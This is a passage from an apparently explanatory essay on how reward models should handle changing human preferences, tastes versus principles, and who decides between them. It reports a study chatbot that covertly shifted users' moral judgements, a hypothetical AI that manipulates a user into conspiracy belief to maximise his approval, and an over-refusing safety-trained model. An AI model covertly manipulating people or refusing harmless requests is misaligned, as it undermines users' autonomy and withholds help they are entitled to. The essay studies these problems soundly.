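Each φ is a score from the language model, usually one of those probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, to each of about 6,700 prompts. A program then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers as the policy required. This adjustment takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

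The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to check and improve the instructions for the language model. They compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary safety labels from experienced annotators and one trained only to be helpful.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests that the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
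| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human labels produced the safest model, but it refused harmless requests far more often. In one example, it wouldn't explain how to steal a base in baseball. The first version refused every safe request in the test because the labels contained too few examples of a refusal being ranked below another answer. Annotators had also favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

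In one experiment, Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on safety data whose labels had actually gone out of date, and the resulting assistant refused too much. Adding the rules made it safer and reduced unnecessary refusals by 10%. The rules corrected for the old labels without anyone having to give those labels less weight. However, the change was in OpenAI's policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can handle a change in users' tastes.

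Rules are also easy to edit one at a time. A developer who decides that apologies have become tiresome can change the rule about them and keep the ban on disallowed content. But both rules are in the same list, and a rule isn't a principle just because it is written down. How accurately the rules are applied also depends on the model. The largest model classified the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, and suggest combining rules with human preferences for those tasks.

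Developers have since extended the idea beyond safety. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a separate list of weighted criteria for each prompt. For the bleach question, a rubric might give 5 points for warning against the mixture, 3 for naming the gas and 1 for being easy to scan. An easy-to-scan answer that recommends the mixture would get 1 point out of 9, and the developer could drop that criterion if tastes changed. A mathematics problem with one right answer is the special case where the rubric has a single criterion.

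According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers now use rubrics both where no checkable answer exists and alongside checks for right answers. In one study it covers, combining rubrics with these checks worked better than either alone. However, a person or a model has to write criteria for every prompt, and a model that applies them may still favour long answers when judging whether an answer is "complete".

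### Asking again about old answers

Relabelling gives the most direct evidence of whether an old preference still holds. The developer has people today judge the same answers from a sample of old comparisons. This is a stricter check than Chen and colleagues' correction with unchanged models.

Some disagreement with the old labels is noise, so the developer needs two new labels for each pair to measure how often today's raters disagree with each other. Suppose two raters disagree with each other on 30% of 4,000 pairs, and each disagrees with the old label on 36%. The 6-point gap suggests that something has changed, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. The developer can then compare the gap for pairs that differ mainly in layout with the gap for pairs that differ mainly in correctness, although these results will be less certain because each group is smaller.

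Relabelling can also reduce the leakage between the two coefficients if the sample includes many pairs in which a short, correct answer is paired with a long, wrong one, because such pairs weaken the correlation between correctness and style. The developer should use only the random sample to estimate how many old labels have changed, since these added pairs aren't typical of the dataset.

The 4,000 pairs need 8,000 new labels, and having a language model provide them would save human work. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compared an AI judge's labels with 155,577 original human votes from Arena. They matched 68% of the time, so replacing the votes with the judge's choices would reverse nearly 50,000 of them. Some of those votes may have been careless or out of date, but the judge may also have been wrong, and the match rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

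A cheaper option is to have AI choose which labels people should check. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran an independent reward model on public preference datasets and found a fair number of pairs in which it scored the rejected answer higher. A developer could send these pairs to human raters first, but the reward model may have its own bias towards style, so the pairs it flags aren't necessarily the outdated ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses labels that people have verified to guide a language model as it labels many more. The same process could update a large dataset if people verified new labels on old answers, but any mistake in the verified set would spread through the rest.

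### Which remedies have faced real change?

Most of the evidence comes from changes that researchers simulated, or from tests with no change over time at all.

| Remedy | Change in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting whole labels | Simulated switches between sets of labels | Better than no discount |
| Discounting whole ratings | Six years of real film ratings | Worse than no discount |
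| Steady and changing parameters | Six years of real film ratings | Better than steady parameters alone |
| Selective forgetting | Inverted ratings | Better than uniform forgetting |
| Separate scores (*ODIN*, ArmoRM) | None | No evidence on drift |
| Written rules | Real safety labels from an older policy | Safer, with fewer unnecessary refusals |
| Relabelling with AI help | None | No evidence on drift |

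The two real cases support dividing the model or adding rules rather than discounting everything. But the film ratings involved changes in taste with no principles to protect, and the safety labels involved a change in a company's rules. Neither test covered the situation the proposal assumes, in which people's tastes in AI answers change while their standards for truth and harm stay the same.

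## Should principles be exempt from fading?

A developer who could separate style from principles would still need a reason to let only style fade. Principles don't always outlast tastes, so durability isn't a sufficient reason. The better arguments for exempting principles concern their authority, the consequences of mistakes, and how assistants influence the people who judge them.

### Authority and the cost of mistakes

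Bullet points are good in an answer mainly because people like them, so recent votes are the right evidence about them. But cleaning advice that could poison someone is unsafe regardless of how people vote.

That is a good argument against letting new votes overrule a principle, but it applies equally to old votes. If votes don't give a principle its authority, the votes of 2023 didn't either. Old labels are only evidence about what is true or harmful, and some are poor evidence because the raters missed an error or had no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that nobody can align a model to values the data never measured. So the argument supports protecting the principle itself, perhaps as a written rule, more than keeping every old label that seems to express it.

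The argument from cost is easier to state with numbers. Suppose votes for a safety standard have fallen, and the developer has to decide whether to drop it. Let p be the probability that the standard really is out of date, K the cost of keeping an outdated standard, and D the cost of dropping a sound one. Dropping it is the better choice when

p × K > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + K)

For a matter of tone, either mistake might do 1 unit of harm, so the developer should follow the votes once p passes 50%. For a warning about poisonous gas, a needless warning might do 1 unit of harm and a missing one 50, so the developer should keep the warning unless p is above 50/51, or about 98%.

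This justifies asking for much stronger evidence before changing a principle, but it doesn't make the principle permanent. It also assumes that keeping an outdated principle does little harm. An assistant that still condemned sex outside marriage would shame people who had done nothing wrong. If the harm from that mistake is also set at 50, the threshold falls back to 50%.

### When assistants change the people who judge them

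A fixed standard could also resist changes in people's judgement that the models themselves cause. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral the acts in various scenarios were. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

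| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

One weakness of the design is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people give them again. The neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they wouldn't reveal this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the sample is small. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. Some effects of talking to a model may also wear off. *Deflecting the Value Compass*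 (2026) reports a temporary shift in people's priorities towards personal concerns.

If next year's labellers spend this year talking to an assistant, their new labels will partly reflect what the assistant told them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this loop. Several people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements, and the AI combines everyone's opinions and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident opinions, and the cycle repeats.

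Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the trust that the AI places in each person's opinion, and λ₂ the trust that each person places in the AI's. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product is 1, and any more trust leads the group into error. If the product is at or below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Large groups don't necessarily exceed 1, because people may trust each opinion less as the group grows.

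In this model, λ₁ is how strongly the AI learns from people's preferences. If a developer stops the AI from learning a principle from new labels, λ₁ is zero for that principle, which breaks the loop. But people in the model reach the truth because they keep taking their own measurements, and it isn't clear what would count as measuring whether an act is wrong.

The evidence for such a loop in real use is mixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also analyses a year of conversations on WildChat, a public site for chatting with OpenAI's models. By the paper's main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, though, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. For individual heavy users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically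 significant. The researchers aren't certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

### Moral progress and frozen data

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, warns of the opposite danger, that an assistant trained on a static set of preferences can entrench the moral blind spots of its time. People have corrected such blind spots before, most famously by abolishing slavery. If an eighteenth-century company had trained an assistant on its customers' views and exempted their principles from fading, the assistant would have kept defending slavery to their grandchildren.

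The mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also supports this view. In the model, an alignment method that doesn't adapt carries a prominent risk of lock-in, where one set of values becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

*ProgressGym* also tries to study moral change experimentally. It collects texts from 1221 to 2022 and fine-tunes language models on each century's writing to represent the people of that century. It then tests whether an AI system can keep up with the changing values, predict how they will change next, and interact with the simulated people without holding back their moral progress.

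Projecting the trend forward did not consistently outperform retraining on each century's preferences. On the prediction task, projection scored higher with RLHF (29.5 against 23.3), while retraining scored slightly higher with DPO (31.7 against 31.3). The researchers call these results exploratory, and the century models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

The experiments can't settle whether principles should be exempt from fading. None of them included an assistant with frozen principles, so we can't estimate what would be lost by freezing them. The scoring also treats closeness to later centuries as progress. The researchers did this to avoid choosing a moral direction themselves, but a system that correctly anticipated a moral decline would score well for adopting the worse values.

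A frozen dataset also preserves the views of the people who labeled it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow or opaque choice of respondents can bias the result. A developer who exempts old labels from fading keeps the first sample's opinions at full weight, even if a better sample is drawn later.

How much this matters depends on how much the labels shape a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025), which traced models' values through the later stages of training, found that preference data often did little to change the values they displayed. If that holds for a developer's own data, freezing old labels would do less to entrench or protect values than its critics and supporters expect.

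### Tastes that need protection too

Some features that look like style matter a great deal to particular people. Suppose 2% of voters use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud and lets them jump from heading to heading. For them, headings add 3 points to an answer's score. The other 98% have grown tired of headings and subtract 0.2. The average is then

0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (−0.2) = −0.14

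A developer who updated the style coefficient from these votes would train the assistant to avoid headings, even though nobody's principles have changed. People who need headings would lose access to the answer to make the page slightly tidier for everyone else. The developer should either learn which users need headings or treat "everyone can read the answer" as a principle that outranks the average taste.

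Respect raises a different problem because its forms depend on convention. Lovett argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that social conventions can have moral force. Relatives in China who press an adult child to settle down may not be acting wrongly, whereas in England stricter social rules protect adult children from that pressure. On this view, an obligation to address people formally lasts as long as the convention does. A developer should therefore update the form of address when the convention changes, and shouldn't weaken the preference for it just because the labels are old.

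### Whose preferences count when a person changes?

Both sides of the argument assume that a developer can choose the right moment in a person's life from which to take their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that choice. Most training methods represent what a person wants with one fixed set of scores. In the paper's model, a person can be in any of several cognitive states, which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each state has its own scores for everything the AI might do, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

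Take Bob, who isn't interested in conspiracy theories. He gives 10 points to a day when the AI leaves him alone and −100 to a day when it shows him conspiracy theories. After one such day he becomes a believer, and his scores change to −100 for being left alone and 100 for more conspiracy theories. If the AI leaves him alone for a day, he goes back to his old self. The totals over ten days depend on which Bob does the scoring:

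| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the AI loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he goes along will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but only because he started out uninterested. If he had started out as a believer, those preferences would favour conspiracy theories for all ten days, and the AI would pull him back whenever he began to lose interest.

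Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores any objection the person had at the start |
| Those the person had at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
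| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still invite unwanted influence |
| Those of each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Can still reward quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
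| Every set the person could come to have, with the AI acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Serving a fixed set of preferences can change a person in unexpected ways. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate living as one. An AI that serves his starting preferences encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he has come to hate that life.

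Exempting principles from fading is closest to using the preferences people had at the start. Updating everything from recent votes is closer to using the preferences they have at each moment, which rewards a model for changing those preferences. Regular retraining doesn't guarantee an escape from lock-in, because someone who already believes in conspiracy theories will ask for more of them in every new round of labelling.

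These invented cases show only that each answer can fail, not how often. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Fixed principles with fresh applications

One compromise is to keep the principle fixed and update the judgements that apply it. Suppose a labeller in 2024 preferred an answer that recommended a painkiller, and a regulator withdraws the drug in 2026. The labeller was right to want safe and accurate advice, but by the same principle, the other answer is now better. The developer should reverse the label, because discounting it would still train the model to recommend the drug, only less strongly.

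Fixing a principle while leaving its application open works well where the principle is clear and the facts can be looked up. It works less well for moral change, because someone has to decide how general the fixed principle is. Both sides of the dispute over slavery could have accepted "Treat people as equals" while disagreeing about who counted as an equal. If that was a dispute about application, one of the largest moral changes in history happened in the part the developer leaves open, and fixing the principle would have protected very little. A more specific principle, such as a ban on sex outside marriage, constrains the assistant but is also more likely to be wrong.

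Even with a fixed list of principles, a developer has to decide how to weigh them against each other. In the kidney-allocation studies, people wavered most when two considerations they cared about conflicted. If the developer takes the weights from recent votes, the balance between honesty and kindness could drift even though both remain on the list.

Models can also influence how people apply principles. Teng and colleagues' chatbot changed how people rated particular acts. Someone can still believe that favouritism is wrong while becoming more relaxed about the manager who promoted a relative. A developer can check new judgements about the painkiller against medical evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's users, but has no equally independent source for how bad favouritism is.

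### Changing principles only by decision

The other compromise allows principles to change, but only when somebody decides to change them and records the reasons. Age never reduces their weight. A shift in the votes can prompt a review, but it can't alter the training directly. This would interrupt the loop between assistants and their users, and critics could dispute those reasons, which they can't do with a discount factor.

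Law already works roughly like this. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) argues that democratic legal systems consolidate a society's shared values and update them as those values change, which would let AI systems stay aligned with people indefinitely. That is optimistic, because American law protected slavery for generations and the people it harmed most had no vote. If principles change only by decision, a bad one remains until someone decides to change it.

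The rules for revising principles also depend on values. A committee that puts consistency first will change more than one that defers to tradition. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, so the original disagreement recurs when people choose how to resolve it. The paper adds that revision must be able to change the framework through which people understand their values, so updating faster isn't enough. For example, reviewers who could only raise or lower the weight on harm to humans would never conclude that harm to animals matters.

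*Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choice-based methods are poorly suited to showing how and why someone's moral preferences changed, so reviewers would need to ask people to explain a sample of their choices. Even then, someone an assistant has persuaded may repeat its arguments.

Even with these limits, the second compromise has a stronger case than permanent exemption. The arguments from authority, cost and influence count only against changing a principle automatically, not against changing it for a good reason.

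### What makes a change legitimate?

Reviewers would still have to distinguish real improvements in people's views from the results of manipulation. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract from a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, describes two failures to avoid: causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones.

We can't tell the difference from the scores people give. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. The scores and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases the same way.

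We could plausibly judge a change in someone's views by how it came about. Whichever view they ended up with, the change seems legitimate if they looked for arguments on both sides, understood what was influencing them and could have stopped at any point, but not if a chatbot steered them without their knowledge. But most influence falls between these cases. People pick up views from friends, teachers and advertisements without choosing to, and often nobody thinks those views are any less their own.

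*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, turns a similar idea into instructions for classifying conversations. Signs of distortion include the user later feeling talked into a moral position, or saying that a new view isn't who they are and blaming the AI. A sign of legitimate development is that the new view fits the person's deeper commitments.

These instructions should identify people who regret a change, but they will miss people who never notice it, as apparently happened with Teng and colleagues' participants. The test of deeper commitments can also give the wrong result, because a slaveholder whose whole outlook supported slavery might have had to abandon some of those commitments to become an abolitionist.

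There may not even be a clear starting point for measuring the change. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. Only 36% agreed when this question came first, but 73% agreed when it followed a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union. The essay argues that many of these people had no firm value behind either answer, and that making their values precise requires a value judgement.

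To test whether the assistant caused a shift, a developer could randomly give some users a different version and compare the two groups' later judgements. This would show whether the assistant influenced users, but not whether that influence was legitimate, because people also change their minds when an assistant tells them something true. The developer could then tell people how the assistant had influenced them and ask for their judgement again. If they kept the same view, there would be more reason to treat it as their own, although people sometimes defend a view simply because they have already stated it.

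## Who decides what counts as a mere taste?

Before a developer can let tastes fade, people have to separate them from principles. They often treat this as a technical step. When LMSYS picked length, lists, headers and bold for style control, it decided that a vote won by those features shouldn't count towards a model's strength. Researchers who list features, companies that write instructions for labellers and people who draft model specifications make the same kind of decision.

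### Two targets and seventeen spoilers

In *SEAL* (unrelated to Scale's leaderboard of the same name), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) sorted features openly. They studied two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries. The later one was also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harm.

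GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer in HH-RLHF for 19 features. The researchers called helpfulness and harmlessness "target" features, because those were what the dataset was supposed to teach. They called the other 17 "spoiler" features, meaning things a reward model picks up by accident. They then estimated how many points each feature adds to an answer's score when the others stay the same:

score = baseline for the prompt + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …

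| Feature of the answer | List | β before HH-RLHF | β after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Target | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | Target | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | Spoiler | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive in tone | Spoiler | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | Spoiler | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | Spoiler | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Honest | Spoiler | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data mostly had its intended effect. The reward model gave far more weight to harmlessness and less to eloquence. It also learned to penalise breaches of privacy. Few people would call that an accident worth undoing, but privacy is on the spoiler list. If a developer treated everything on that list as a taste and multiplied each coefficient by 0.95 every month, the privacy penalty would shrink from 1.10 points to 0.32 in two years.

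Revel and colleagues never suggested this. They built the list to find out what a reward model had learned, and they describe the privacy penalty as desirable. But developers reuse datasets and feature lists for purposes their makers didn't intend, and "everything except our two targets" is a poor definition of taste. Honesty is also on the spoiler list, though its small negative coefficient probably means little. GPT-4 Turbo marked 96% of the preferred answers and 94% of the rejected ones as honest, so there were few dishonest answers to learn from.

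The researchers arrived at the list by trial and error and by reading examples. They recommend that other teams write their own lists, drawing on knowledge of the subject and the culture. Even with an agreed list, labellers can apply it differently. When two smaller models relabelled 1% of the data, their labels for harmlessness largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of their labels for tone and eloquence were entirely uncorrelated with its labels. Eloquence is apparently harder to judge than the number of bullet points, so style can be harder to measure than principles.

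The two targets also leave many choices unexplained. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness. People's choices in those pairs must have come from some other feature, from differences too small for a yes-or-no mark to capture, or from noise.

The later reward model still disagreed with the human label in 26% of all pairs. In the pairs where both reward models disagreed with the human, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time when it had a preference. Revel and colleagues suspect that many of these labels are noisy, and they may be right. But the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also be making the same mistake about what is helpful. A developer who discards the labels because two models disagree with them is using the models' judgments to define helpfulness.

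### Papers that never define a value

Revel and colleagues published their list, so anyone can dispute it. Most research on aligning AI with human values gives readers less to dispute. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four influential papers, collected 576 that cite them, and kept 94 from 2016 to 2024 that were about aligning models with values. At least two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

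| What the paper does | Share of papers | How often two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Doesn't refer to a specific group whose values the model should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The last figure is very unreliable, because the readers agreed on that question only about half the time. The first is also rough, because agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.22 for the question about definitions, compared with 0.47 for the question about preferences. Smart and colleagues write as critics of the field, and their sample stops in 2024.

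Still, only a large error could turn 79% into a minority. A paper that uses "preferences" and "values" interchangeably doesn't distinguish principles from tastes, so its method will treat a demand for safety the same way as a liking for bullet points. Its researchers have classified everything as a preference without discussing that choice.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (OpenAI, 2022), one of the four starting papers, acknowledges more frankly than most that its procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, not with human values in general. That group was mostly the company's labellers and researchers.

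### The wording of an instruction

Written definitions also have problems. Revel and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to mark an answer as harmless if it was "harmless to the human", meaning the person in the conversation. Suppose a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, and the assistant explains how. Under a literal reading of the definition, that answer is harmless because it doesn't harm the manager. Separate features for discrimination and privacy would catch some harm to other people, but those features are spoilers. A strict reader would therefore count harm to the user as protected and much of the harm to everyone else as spoilers. GPT-4 Turbo may have read the phrase more generously, as a person might.

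The instructions didn't cover conflicts between the two targets, so the researchers needed a rule for those as well. Under their rule, a helpful but harmful answer was better than a harmless but unhelpful one. A team that cared more about safety would reverse the rule, and the same marks would then produce the opposite preference.

When a company rewrites a definition, its older labels no longer mean the same thing as its new ones. If "harmful" covered only physical injury in 2024 and includes emotional dependence in 2026, an answer that encouraged dependence could have passed in 2024 without any labeller approving of it. Comparing the two years would suggest people had become stricter. Developers should store the exact instructions with each label so they can later check whether the definition changed or people's opinions did.

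### Rules that users can and can't change

Developers publish their division between tastes and principles in model specifications. OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction in its Model Spec one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | What it contains | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Mostly prohibitions, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction | Nobody in a conversation |
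| System | Rules that OpenAI may vary by product or by the user's age | OpenAI |
| Developer | Instructions from companies that build on the model, and some defaults | Those companies, for the defaults |
| User | Requests from users, and defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity | Users and those companies, but only explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone and style | Anyone, even by implication |

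A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. But according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", so a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it explicitly.

The proposal to let only style fade uses truthfulness as its clearest example of a principle, but OpenAI treats it as a default that a user can switch off. OpenAI's scheme in effect has three categories, which a developer could borrow for stored preferences. Recent votes could update tone automatically, a recorded decision could update the standard for truthfulness, and votes could have no influence on the rules about weapons.

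The analogy is limited because the levels determine who can override a rule during a conversation, not how long the rule will last. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record several changes to the upper levels.

| Date | Change to the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | OpenAI renames the top level from "Platform" to "Root" and places it above "System", which had previously had equal authority |
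| 27 October 2025 | A new root-level section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant |
| 18 December 2025 | New principles cover users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI clarifies how to handle false premises and removes outdated guidance for older models |

The October change put part of what might pass for tone under a fixed rule. Users can still adjust ChatGPT's warmth in a menu, next to the setting for emoji. But if affectionate language would encourage someone to depend on the assistant, the root-level rule applies whatever the user has chosen. Warmth is now partly a matter of taste and partly a matter of principle. A reward model with one coefficient for warmth can't represent that, because the coefficient stays the same when warmth becomes a reason to stay away from other people.

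Some guidance goes out of date without any change in taste or principle. The Model Spec used to tell models to show their working before giving the answer to a hard calculation. OpenAI explains that newer models learn to do this in training, so they no longer need the advice.

OpenAI handles most changes of style outside the Model Spec. Between January and May 2026, it announced five updates to the style of ChatGPT's everyday models. It made them more conversational in January and more measured in February. In March it cut back on caveats, and then on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May it cut back on answers that were too long or had too many bullet points.

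OpenAI made five changes of style in five months, compared with four announced revisions of the Model Spec in about a year. This fits the idea that style needs updating more often, but OpenAI sets both schedules, so it is evidence about the company's habits more than about people's tastes. One of the five changes, the removal of "unnecessary" caveats, is hard to accept as purely stylistic. OpenAI cited user feedback and presented the change as an improvement to the flow of conversation, but whether a caveat is necessary depends on the facts, and users who find caveats annoying may not know them.

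Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Anthropic has also trained models on written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, object that such methods bypass human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance. OpenAI's revisions suggest that written principles can change, but this only partly answers the objection, because most of the people who disagree are outside the company that revises them.

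### Different raters, different harms

Ali and colleagues tested how much ratings depend on who gives them. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters.

The researchers report that people disagreed in 85.3% of cases. They counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". By this measure, three people rating at random would disagree 96% of the time.

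The differences between groups are more informative. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People in their fifties rated them 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. These figures come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating rather than how far apart the ratings were on the scale. The study reports no difference between the two countries.

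Ratings of toxicity, which is a judgement about harm, depended on who was rating, and so did ratings of emotional awareness, which is at least partly about manner. A developer therefore can't find the principles by looking for features everybody agrees on.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The method of combining the ratings made a bigger difference.

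| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement is a signal worth preserving. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because averaging also combines everyone's ratings into one number and did nearly as well as preserving the disagreement. Majority voting may do worse because it ignores how strongly the minority objected. If two people rate an answer 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. Keeping only unanimous ratings did poorly, but that could be largely because it discards most of the data. An engineer who picks majority voting for convenience can affect what a model treats as harmful more than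 a manager who decides whether to recruit men or women as raters.

### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. But OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the text of the Model Spec. The study was also limited to people who could read English.

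OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says it is less likely to change rules that sit higher in its hierarchy. This is sensible because participants judged each case alone and might, for example, approve of erotica without thinking about how to keep it from children. But it means that the public has the most influence over rules that OpenAI has already classed as adjustable, while people who think a rule is in the wrong class have the least influence.

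The same data also include participants' ratings of criteria for a good answer, from −10 for "avoid this" to 10 for "do this", as *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes. Participants could also write their own criteria. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

For the manager's question about not hiring women, participants wanted the assistant to state a clear moral objection and also to keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone. One person wants the assistant to condemn discrimination as a matter of principle, while another thinks, as a matter of taste or principle, that it shouldn't lecture. The researchers also made a shorter version of the dataset, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. It leaves out both the moral objection and the neutral tone, and keeps the warning about legal risks, the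 challenge to sexist stereotypes, the business case for women leaders and the ban on advertising for men only.

The full version preserves the conflict, but combining it into one score requires another choice. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so each has only one rating. A criterion that its writer rated 10 contributes 10 points, while one that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. One person's strongest wish therefore counts for nearly as much as the moderate view of 16 people. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim this is the best formula, and they released the data partly so that others could try different ones.

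In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. So the criteria do predict preferences to some extent, but they predict a group's much better than an individual's.

These criteria come closer than ordinary labels to recording why people chose an answer, but the scale measures how much people care, not whether they see a matter as moral. Participants could do some of the classifying themselves if they were also asked Turiel's question, whether something would still be wrong if the guidelines allowed it.

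### Developers, raters, users or governments?

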